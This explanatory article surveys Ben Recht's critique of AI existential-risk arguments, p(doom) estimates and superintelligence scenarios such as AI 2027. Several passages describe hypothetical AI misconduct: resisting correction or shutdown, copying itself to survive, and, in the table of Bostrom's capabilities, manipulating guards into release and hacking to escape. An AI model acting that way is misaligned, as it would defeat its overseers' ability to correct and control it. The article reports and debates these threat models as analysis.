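# Ben Recht's critique of AI existential risk arguments and p(doom) numbers

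## Who is Ben Recht, and which claims is he disputing?

Ben Recht is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who criticizes the idea that artificial intelligence may wipe out humanity. People who take that idea seriously call the danger an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Many of them estimate its probability, which they call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Recht objects to these estimates, to the scenarios that accompany them, and to much of what is called AI safety. He makes his case mainly on his blog, "arg min", and has written a book on mathematical decision-making, *The Irrational Decision* (2026).

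The blog is named after notation from optimization, the branch of mathematics in which Recht made much of his career. "Arg min" stands for the input at which a function takes its smallest value. Training an AI model is a problem of this type, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model makes few errors on its training data. In 2007 Recht and Ali Rahimi published a method that replaces a slow calculation in pattern recognition with a fast random approximation, and ten years later the field's main conference gave them its award for lasting work. Rahimi gave the acceptance speech, which he and Recht had written together. The speech was about the field's lack of rigour, not extinction, and in it Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists got real results in areas such as metallurgy and glass-making, but they also believed that they could turn base metals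 into gold. Rahimi said researchers were now building systems for health care and public debate with methods whose success they could not explain.

Recht's interest in forecasts of doom is part of a wider interest in forecasting. In August 2026 he announced a graduate seminar, "Forecasting: A Critical Retrospective", and began to write up its classes on the blog. In *Fall Semester Announcements* (2026), he explained that he wanted to compare fields that make predictions, from astronomy and seismology to millenarianism, the expectation that the world is about to end, and to ask why people forecast as well as how. A weather report helps someone decide whether to pack an umbrella, while a prediction of the end of the world bears on whether to lobby a government over its energy plans. The prediction of doom rests on far weaker evidence, and an error in it would do far more harm. He also pointed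 out that people make some forecasts to bring a future about and others to prevent one. Most warnings about AI are meant to prevent a disaster, which makes them hard to grade because the disaster never comes if the warning works.

In the announcement, Recht asks whether predictions of superintelligent robots, the last topic on his list, are anything more than a way for the people who make them to justify their greed and their working hours. By December he was calling his complaint about forecasting in general "metrical determinism". *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), his retrospective on the course, explains that once forecasters have chosen what to count and how to grade the result, the choice of method is largely settled, so the important decisions are about how to represent the world in countable form. Recht still recommends imagining what might go wrong and planning how to respond. He notes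 that nobody can predict the time and place of an earthquake, but a sense of how often earthquakes happen helps a city write its building rules.

### The argument for existential risk

Recht opposes the argument that AI systems may become better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, that their aims may not match ours, and that we may then be unable to stop them.

A system that far exceeded humans in this way would be a superintelligence. None exists, but AI companies are openly trying to build one. The route that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI, including its own successors, so that each advance speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, thinks this process will start soon. Wennerberg reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) that the group forecast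 in its November 2026 update that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would arrive in 2027. If such a system can build better systems, the pace of improvement no longer depends on how many researchers a company can hire.

The worry about aims applies even without malice, because engineers do not write a model's goals into it line by line. They reward behaviour in training, and a system can earn the reward for reasons that later lead it to act in ways its makers did not want. No existing method reliably solves the problem of alignment, which is making an AI pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The second half of this step, familiar from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and almost none can be reached by a system that someone has switched off. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore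 have reason to gather power and resist correction.

Anyone trying to stop it would face an opponent better than they are at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. The programmer Armin Ronacher's view is useful here because he is not an alarmist. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) doubts that we are anywhere close to an agent that would copy itself onto other machines in order to survive, but he places this within "the realm of possibility". He also points to the outside systems that AI agents had already hacked in 2026, and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic seem able to lose track of what their own systems are doing. Those break-ins are evidence that people can lose control of AI agents, but much weaker evidence that they would lose it permanently.

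Much of the argument's force comes from the word "may", because its defenders do not have to show that catastrophe is likely, only that the three steps together are too probable to ignore when the loss would be total. They do not have to be fatalists either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the risks seriously enough to plan against them, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the conviction that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

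Recht questions whether p(doom) numbers measure anything and whose wishes the doom scenarios express. He still thinks highly of the technology. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and its rivals "amazing technology", and he admits that the older AI critics he most admires would not have expected automated coding to work so well. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) calls the doomsayers a "millenarian death cult" but also describes them as "sincerely convinced they are right". Paris Marx, by contrast, regards apocalypse stories as a way to hype AI products and play down their ordinary harms, as Wennerberg recounts.

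### What p(doom) means

The term "p(doom)" began as a joke. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces it to the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, in the late 2000s. By autumn 2026 it had become "suddenly mainstream", as the economist and columnist Tim Harford put it in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People often give one without a date or a definition of doom, so two figures that look comparable may refer to different events or periods. The most discussed figure of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate is unusually clear because it specifies an event and a deadline. Amodei's number, which Ronacher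 gives as 10 to 25%, is for something closer to "something bad happening". In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, as quoted by Wennerberg, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment will have left people dead, enslaved, or caught in collateral damage such as a major war. That covers a wider event than Hubinger's figure and a much shorter period.

The deadline makes a large difference to what an estimate means. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to about 1% a year, while a 20% chance each year would compound to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, over the decade. This does not convert one estimate into the other, because neither man said that the danger is constant and the events differ. But on these assumptions, 10% and 20% describe very different levels of risk, even though the figures look close. Deadlines also sometimes change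 when estimates are repeated. A week after Hubinger's post, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a critique of the habit of quoting such numbers, changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030", some six years too early.

Even a p(doom) with a clear event and a firm date differs from everyday percentages, which usually rest on a frequency, the share of comparable cases in which something happens. The Cosmos Institute's example is John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone who doubted him could redo the calculation from the same records.

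Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability with no such records behind it. It expresses how strongly a person believes something. Such numbers are commonly interpreted as betting odds, so someone who gives an event a 10% chance should consider nine-to-one odds fair. Subjective probabilities follow the same rules of arithmetic as frequencies, so a person can calculate one from parts. If someone gives each of the three steps in the argument above a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have come true, the product is 12.5%. At 30% per step it is 2.7%, and at 80% it is 51%. The multiplication is correct in each case, but the inputs are statements of belief, so the result is also a statement of belief and not an observed frequency.

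Several writers made this point in the weeks after Hubinger's post. "Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction event", Gold wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), and no established field has a record of predicting one. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum essay, argues that the chance of a bridge collapsing differs structurally from a p(doom) of 15%, although both are written as probabilities. Recht had already raised the issue by the third lecture of his seminar. In *Every Day You See One More Card*, Recht (2026) asks what it takes to turn past observations into a forecast, and begins with two cases from the astronomer Edmond Halley: the return of a comet, where we trust the past a great deal, and the price of one person's insurance policy, where we trust it far less. The past is even less of a guide to human extinction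 by AI, since there are no past cases.

The lack of cases does not favour the optimists. In response to the news about Anthropic that September, the software developer and blogger Manton Reece wrote that he increasingly thought the risk to humanity was 0% (Reece (2026)). That figure is also a subjective probability, and it is more extreme than Hubinger's.

### From a resignation to "p(doom) week"

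Hubinger was joining an argument that his colleague Jacob Coxon had started on Tuesday 8 September 2026 by resigning from Anthropic in a public post on X. Coxon had worked at OpenAI for three years and at Anthropic for some months, and according to Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, he had concluded that no company was developing AI responsibly. He gave up stock options shortly before Anthropic was expected to go public, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though it has no bearing on whether he was right. His charge that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives" spread. Two days later, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quoted it alongside the 10% figure and raised the question of how the lawyers preparing the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings would word such a risk for investors.

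Anthropic answered within weeks. On 29 September Reuters reported, in a passage that Reece reproduces, that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. It filed the prospectus on 26 October. The document ran to 420 pages, with risk factors on pages 26 to 120, as Carpenter noted in *AI's exciting investment opportunity* (2026). A prospectus warning differs from Hubinger's statement because companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose material risks, and shareholders can sue over what a company leaves out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how probable anyone at Anthropic thinks extinction is, and it gives no percentage to compare with Hubinger's.

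Anthropic then went public in November. It priced its shares at $83 on Wednesday the 18th, above the range it had announced, and trading opened on the Nasdaq the next day. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) called it the largest offering in history. Anthropic was the first company devoted to building the most advanced AI models to go public, ahead of OpenAI, as Shultz observed in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026).

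Recht marked the occasion with what he called "p(doom) week". The timing was partly luck, because his seminar was due to reach the subject anyway. On 6 November, in a post on the mathematics of prediction, *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026), he had promised readers "that whole p(doom) thing" after a class on prediction markets, which met on 10 November. *The Doom Franchise*, whose header reads "We continue p(doom) week", appeared on Tuesday 17 November as the write-up of the next class. It compares forecasts of AI catastrophe with the overpopulation forecasts of the 1970s. *The Reverent in the Right* came out on the 19th, the first day of trading. It congratulates his friends at Anthropic on their new wealth and urges them to quit and help build open AI models instead. By 23 November, in *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026), he had moved on to forecasts that use stories instead of numbers.

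Recht's views predate the flotation. In 2019 he compiled a reading list for newcomers to AI and for graduate students who had heard only the field's own account of itself. It included articles by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who both see the fear of superintelligence as a reflection of Silicon Valley. In a 2025 post Recht wrote that the articles "hold up remarkably well", and he returned to the list again in *The Reverent in the Right*.

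Recht makes three criticisms in these writings. He argues that numerical probabilities of doom give guesses "illusory objectivity". He calls superintelligence scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by the AI Futures Project, "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what AI companies want to build. His post "The Banal Evil of AI Safety" criticizes the AI safety field for overlooking the harm that AI products do to people now.

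## Why does Recht reject numerical probabilities of doom?

Recht thinks that a number makes a guess about the future look like a measurement, and that people who present their guesses this way gain more influence over policy than their evidence deserves. He makes this argument in *The Doom Franchise*, where he writes that anxious people have often banded together and read their troubles as signs of the end, and that the believers around him in the San Francisco Bay Area are unusual only in their use of scientific computation. The post is about simulations and scenarios and doesn't examine Hubinger's 10% or any other p(doom). His objection still applies to these figures, because a p(doom) also looks like the result of a calculation and usually comes without a model that a critic could examine.

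### The overpopulation forecasts

Recht cites two books about overpopulation as precedents. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies, backed similar fears with a computer model called World3. In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, Recht (2026) traces the model to Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who had turned to social science. Forrester's simulations start with quantities such as population, pollution and natural resources, add rules for how each affects the others, and calculate their values step by step into the future. Forrester argued that policymakers already rely on mental models, and that a computer model at least lets others see and change its assumptions.

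Recht is not persuaded, because the modeller still chooses the rules. In Forrester's simulation of cities, four liberal programmes, including job training and low-cost housing, caused urban decline. Recht suspects that this result had more to do with Forrester's politics than with cities. If small changes in a system can have large effects, a single bad assumption can also greatly change the result. Recht also draws on the historian Kevin Baker's argument that people trust a simulation more once they can adjust its settings and watch different futures.

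Recht writes that the doom of *The Limits to Growth* "did not play out". That is a fair judgment of Ehrlich, who named a decade and was wrong, but it is premature for World3, the book's computer model. By Recht's account, Forrester's work put the end of the world as late as 2071. In World3's standard run, which assumes that policies do not change, the collapse comes during the 21st century. The Australian researcher Graham Turner compared this run with thirty years of data in 2008 and found a fairly close match. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that the data best fitted two of the model's later scenarios, one ending in collapse and the other in a milder decline. The scenarios had barely diverged by then, so the good fit is weak evidence for a collapse. World3 is therefore an example of a computer adding authority to a prophecy, but the prophecy has not yet failed, and the model did not produce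 probabilities.

### Who gets to decide

Recht also objects that numerical forecasts shut people out of decisions. He draws on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who calls mathematical risk assessments, cost-benefit analyses and forecasts "technologies of hubris". In Recht's summary of her argument, these methods are supposed to give control over an uncertain future by putting numbers on it. Once experts have made a decision technical in this way, the people it affects lose their say because they lack the right training, and so do people with other kinds of expertise. Recht calls this exclusion illiberal.

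Recht (2026) gives a concrete example in *Into the Waves*, which examines the pandemic report that epidemiologists at Imperial College London released in March 2020. They estimated 510,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing, 250,000 if it isolated the sick and protected people at risk, and 20,000 if it shut society down. The estimates had no error bars and came from a simulation with more than 900 parameters, nearly all of them unknown according to Recht. The epidemiologists still concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy". Deciding how much schooling and freedom to give up for fewer deaths is partly a question of values, but a table of death tolls makes it look like a calculation.

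Recht cites Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, in reply to the idea that a bad number calls for more research and a better number. Sarewitz argues that research is poorly suited to ending political disputes. When scientists disagree, they run another experiment, and the new data give them more to argue about. This is good for knowledge, but it lets opponents with different values keep arguing until whoever holds power sets the science aside and decides.

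The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to a test of this on AI risk. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. Sarewitz would predict this result, but it would also occur if the decisive evidence arrived only after 2030.

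Recht's treatment of climate change complicates his case. He is more sympathetic to climate activists than to AI doomsayers, but describes their forecasts in similar terms, with exponential curves, tipping points and supercomputers. The one difference he mentions is that climate scenarios are "consistent with centuries of climate evidence". He does not develop this important point. Physicists know how greenhouse gases trap heat, and climate scientists have compared old projections with the temperatures that followed. The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a similar distinction using asteroids. Scientists can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record because they agree on the mechanism and can measure what goes into it, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

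This distinction justifies trusting climate forecasts more, but it concerns evidence, while Jasanoff's and Sarewitz's objections are political. Climate modeling on supercomputers excludes the public at least as thoroughly as p(doom) estimates do. If good evidence is enough to justify using climate models anyway, then the problem with a p(doom) is that it rests on too little evidence, not that it is a number.

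### A narrow idea of rationality

Recht gives a more general reason for suspicion in his book *The Irrational Decision*. He argues that one kind of rationality, choosing whatever maximizes a measurable benefit on average, works well on a limited class of problems, but that people have applied it far beyond those problems. Reboot's review *How We Became (Ir)rational* retells his story of an early attempt to calculate the cheapest adequate diet. The resulting diet cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. It was very close to the cheapest that met the stated requirements, but few people would want to eat it.

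The reviewer Kun (2026) draws a test from the book for when the method is suitable. The goal must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the people affected must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and someone must be able to write the problem as an optimization. The reviews discuss diets, poker and medical trials and do not mention p(doom), but the test can be applied to it. Treating extinction as a statistical risk means multiplying its probability by the size of the loss and comparing the product with the cost of prevention. People do not agree on what counts as doom, and many of those affected, including Recht, do not accept the calculation as good enough. Cho (2026), in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, adds that a choice made this way is right on average over a population, but people wrongly assume that it is right for each individual. Humanity has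 only one future, so there is no population of outcomes to average over.

Kun agrees with much of this but complains that Recht never explains what the other ways of knowing are. This omission matters for AI because a government that rejects the calculation still has to decide what to do. In *The Irrational Decision*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America, Bultheel (2026) describes Recht's conclusion more modestly, saying that some goals cannot be quantified, which limits how far people can automate decisions.

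### Can anyone test a p(doom)?

Recht treats forecasts about AI as claims that can fail. In *The Reverent in the Right*, he notes that *AI 2027* predicted the stock market would rise 30% in 2026, and that it did not. He complains that doomsayers want credit for their successful predictions and shrug off the others. Critics often say that a p(doom) is unfalsifiable, but Recht does not make that argument there, in *The Doom Franchise*, or in his seminar posts on simulation, prediction markets and soothsayers.

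Other writers make the stronger charge. The Cosmos Institute's title, *Not Even Wrong*, is a physicist's insult for ideas too vague to test. Harford draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasters accountable by having them define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" if the forecast is that everyone will die.

A simple example, which is not Recht's, shows how little anyone would learn by waiting to see which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1, the ratio of the 99% and 90% chances they gave to survival. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should end up about 52% to 48% in favour of the second. Both forecasters would also do very well on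 the Brier score, a common scoring rule that squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and they would score 0.01 and 0.0001. If humanity dies out, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one, but nobody will be alive to use it.

The problem is that extinction is a single event, not that its probability is low. If there were a hundred separate events of this kind and none happened, the factor would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, and it would be clear who was the better forecaster. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the same point about priors, the beliefs people hold before they see the evidence. If people start with very different priors, years without a catastrophe do little to bring their beliefs closer together.

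Treating p(doom) as betting odds, the usual way to interpret a subjective probability, does not help either, because anyone who bets on extinction and wins cannot collect. In *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market*, Recht (2026) also denies that prediction markets produce probabilities "in any reasonable sense" on any subject. He supports this broader claim mostly with scorn for gamblers, but the case against betting on extinction does not depend on it.

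### Good scores without understanding

Defenders of p(doom) can answer that a forecaster earns trust on questions that do resolve. The Cosmos Institute explains why this works for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. When one of them gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of those happened. The institute doubts that this match between stated probabilities and outcomes, called calibration, carries over to extinction, since a good record on elections is little help in judging a forecast of an event with no precedent.

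In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, Recht argues that a forecaster can score well on calibration without understanding anything. For example, if it rains on three days in ten in a town, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if they know nothing else about the weather. Recht describes a more sophisticated technique called defensive forecasting. The forecaster keeps a running total of past errors, raises the next forecast if events have been happening more often than predicted, and lowers it if they have been happening less often. Because the forecaster knows the grading rule in advance, they can always choose a next forecast that keeps the total near zero, whatever happens.

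Recht counts scoring rules such as the Brier score among the measures that forecasters can game like this. He is right that a high score does not prove understanding, but the mathematics guarantees only that the bookkeeper will do about as well as the best of a set of rules fixed beforehand. A meteorologist who knows which mornings will be wet can still beat all of them. The trick also needs a long series of resolved questions, which doesn't exist for extinction. Recht's result therefore weakens calibration as a credential, but it doesn't show how to fake a good p(doom) or recognize one.

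In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but says researchers still have to learn how their performance declines on unusual ones. One attempt to learn this is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), in which several leading AI models estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes. Harford sees an advantage in including smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because people can observe them and may learn something about the larger risks. That partly answers the scoring problem, but a thousand people could die because a criminal misused an AI system, and those deaths would be weak evidence about whether such systems will escape human control.

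### How far apart are the estimates?

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4% and a median of 5% for human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within a hundred years. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When the question specified that humans would lose control of AI systems, the median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different respondents answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the estimates plainly depend on how the question is worded.

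The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with experts on the risks in question from June to October 2022. The two groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. A newer panel of AI experts, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, considered a different event, the death of more than 10% of the world's population.

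| Who | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, newer panel | More than 10% of people dead | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% |
| AI models, AIRO, 2026 | About 10% of people dead | 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% |

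The older rows are mainly of historical interest, because the people who made those estimates misjudged how fast AI would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, for AI advances that did happen, superforecasters in the tournament had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, so their worse performance on this one supports the Cosmos Institute's doubt. It also makes their 0.38% less reassuring. They more than quadrupled that estimate when they assumed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, so the low figure depended partly on an expectation of slow progress. Still, their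 mistakes about the speed of AI progress don't prove that they are wrong about its danger.

Some of those most worried about AI dislike p(doom) too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for two decades, has compared it to the way people at parties used to trade made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, a habit he spent years trying to stop. The title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a conditional claim. A p(doom) doesn't separate the condition from the outcome, so someone who thinks superintelligence would certainly kill everyone but expects governments to ban it could give the same low number as someone who thinks it would be harmless. The forum essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that doom has no agreed definition. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a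 BBC interview that Harford quotes, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Why use numbers at all?

Alexander defends such estimates in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, arguing that a percentage states an opinion more clearly than a word does. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance of reaching Mars than on a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both, so the listener has to ask which the speaker meant. This is a good answer to the objection that a probability is meaningless without a frequency behind it, but it doesn't address Recht's worry that listeners will mistake a clearly stated opinion for a finding.

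Another argument for numerical probabilities is that policymakers have to act. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues that policy debates are harder without probabilities to refer to. Numbers do help show where people disagree. Two people who say 30% and 70% may want much the same policies, while someone who says 0.1% probably has a different view of the whole problem. But the decision often depends only on whether the risk is above some threshold. A government that would pay for a precaution against any risk above 1% does not need to know whether the figure is 5% or 25%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the danger from AI, yet both groups ranked it as a priority for additional resources.

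Burdensome measures are harder to justify. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers a ban on the open release of AI models, which would burden some people far more than others. A government would have to persuade those people with a probability based on past cases, a well-supported theory, or somebody's judgement. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no agreed theory of how likely it is, which leaves only somebody's judgement. The essay objects only to using extinction forecasts in public policy, and accepts them as academic work and as a help to private decision makers.

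Recht prefers to plan without probabilities. This works for precautions that are cheap or useful in many scenarios, such as a tested procedure for shutting down an AI agent. It helps less when a government has to divide a budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because any division implies a judgement about which dangers are more likely, even if nobody writes the numbers down.

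## Why does Recht call superintelligence scenarios design documents?

People who warn about superintelligence often tell a story instead of giving a percentage. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander and others. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain, which automates its programming early in 2027 and then its research. Soon the company has AI systems that are smarter than its staff and do not share its staff's aims. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can check, and humanity survives with a small committee holding enormous power.

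In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht argues that superintelligence scenarios get undeserved credit as predictions. He thinks forecasters gather what engineers say in conversation and what executives and investors say in speeches, then write it up as the future. He describes the results as "documented KPIs" (key performance indicators, the targets by which a company measures itself), and the companies are receiving trillions of dollars to meet them. In his view, a prediction that comes true shows that the forecaster knows well what the industry wants. This is why he calls the scenarios design documents.

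An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which Recht does not use, helps explain the difference. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two papers may end up with the same words. But if the man comes home with margarine and the paper says butter, the mistake is the shopper's if the paper is his list, and the detective's if it is the record. Recht complains that people read *AI 2027* as if it were the detective's record, when it is closer to the industry's shopping list.

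He supports this by contrasting engineering with science, which Sarewitz argues tends to raise more questions. Recht borrows the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch's comparison of science to a golem, the powerful and clumsy creature of Jewish legend. Engineering, by contrast, "is all about control". Engineers with enough money and authority can make a prediction about their product come true by building it, which an astronomer cannot do for a prediction about a comet. Recht adds that exponential progress requires exponential spending, so the growth in doom scenarios continues only while somebody keeps funding it.

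There is some evidence that stories about superintelligence have shaped the industry's plans as well as recorded them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been trying to warn people about superintelligence, but in 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building it, helped the laboratory DeepMind get funding and mattered in the decision to start OpenAI.

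### Bostrom's six capabilities

In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht calls *AI 2027* "Bostrom fan fiction". He means its plot comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose sixth chapter lists six capabilities that would help an AI escape human control.

| Capability | What a rogue AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve itself or build more capable successors |
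| Strategizing | Pursue distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Win human allies, or persuade its guards to release it |
| Hacking | Escape through security flaws and steal money or computing power |
| Technology research | Invent weapons, surveillance systems and other tools |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy hardware, services and influence |

Intelligence amplification matters most in Bostrom's account because a system can use it to acquire the other five. Recht writes that Anthropic is telling the public it will build a machine "to check exactly these boxes". He also quotes the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who said in 2016 that AI believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working from this "quasi-sociopathic checklist" themselves.

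The claim is true of some rows and not of others. AI companies openly promise economic productivity and new technology, and they are trying to automate their own research. None of them advertises a system that can persuade its guards to release it. Hacking is less clear-cut. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, write that Anthropic "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of its Mythos model by March 2026. The next month the company announced a project to head off the security crisis that this ability might cause. *AI 2027* had predicted something similar, reasoning that training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. That prediction concerns an unwanted side effect of training, which a design document would not include.

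### Diagnosis instead of forecast

Recht begins *The Reverent in the Right* by complaining that people treat a forecaster as a kind of sorcerer when a forecast comes true, but call critics haters when they correctly describe where an imbalance of power will lead. Recht says that these critics offer a diagnosis. A doctor can tell a smoker what is damaging his lungs, while there is still time to do something about it, without predicting when he will die. If nobody deals with the cause, Recht argues, the prediction fulfils itself.

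His examples come from the reading list he made in 2019:

- Ted Chiang argues that technologists who imagine an AI pursuing one goal at any cost are describing their own companies. Recht reads the fear as a way for engineers to avoid their unease about capitalism and concentrated power.
- Cegłowski goes through the case for superintelligence and objects to it point by point. He notes, for example, that Einstein was far cleverer than a cat but would still have struggled to get an unwilling one into a carrier.
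- Stephanie Dick, a historian, shows how researchers have redefined intelligence as their machines have changed.
- David Leslie, an ethicist, reviews a book on AI safety by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Recht's summary, he accuses the field of fear-mongering in scientific language.

Recht says that all four texts "were written before GPT-2", an early language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Two of them were: Cegłowski gave his talk in October 2016, and Chiang's essay came out in December 2017. But Dick's article came out in July 2019 and Leslie's review in October 2019. Recht would be right only if he means the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI held back until November 2019. The mistake barely affects his argument, since all four texts came out about three years or more before ChatGPT and describe attitudes that are still easy to find.

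Recht wrote about those attitudes in his 2025 post on the list, whose title begins "Maybe just believing in AGI makes". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the passage he reproduces in 2026, Recht writes that the imagined AGI has Silicon Valley's values, such as gathering resources and constantly optimizing, and that its builders "think they are building a more powerful version of themselves". He now applies this to Anthropic, arguing that it has become the "unaligned mechanical god" it feared by growing enormously rich, building polluting data centres and using its lawyers to steer policy.

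A critic can be right about the people building AI but wrong about what they will manage to build. Recht partly admits this. He says that automated coding "came to pass" and that Anthropic has remade software engineering, although he calls the result "Super Stack Overflow", after a website where programmers answer one another's questions. He says the four critics would not have foreseen automated coding, but points out in their defence that OpenAI did not expect it in 2016 either, when it was releasing software for training AI on games and other simulated tasks. However, Recht also notes that Anthropic's 2021 pitch already included automated coding. Reading that pitch as a forecast would have given someone a better idea of 2026 than reading only the four critics.

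Recht says that every criticism Cegłowski made of AI enthusiasts is still true, but at least one is now outdated. Cegłowski argued that AI was succeeding because engineers fed huge amounts of data to fairly simple programs, not because programs were improving themselves. AI now does some of the work of building AI. *AI 2027* cites a survey of Anthropic's technical staff in which the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. People can misjudge their own speed, and an earlier controlled trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but that trial used tools from early 2025.

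### Alexander's answer to Pinker

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) discusses the poor record of people who expected AI to stall. Pinker, a psychologist, had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until a machine knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no good reason to expect this just below human level.

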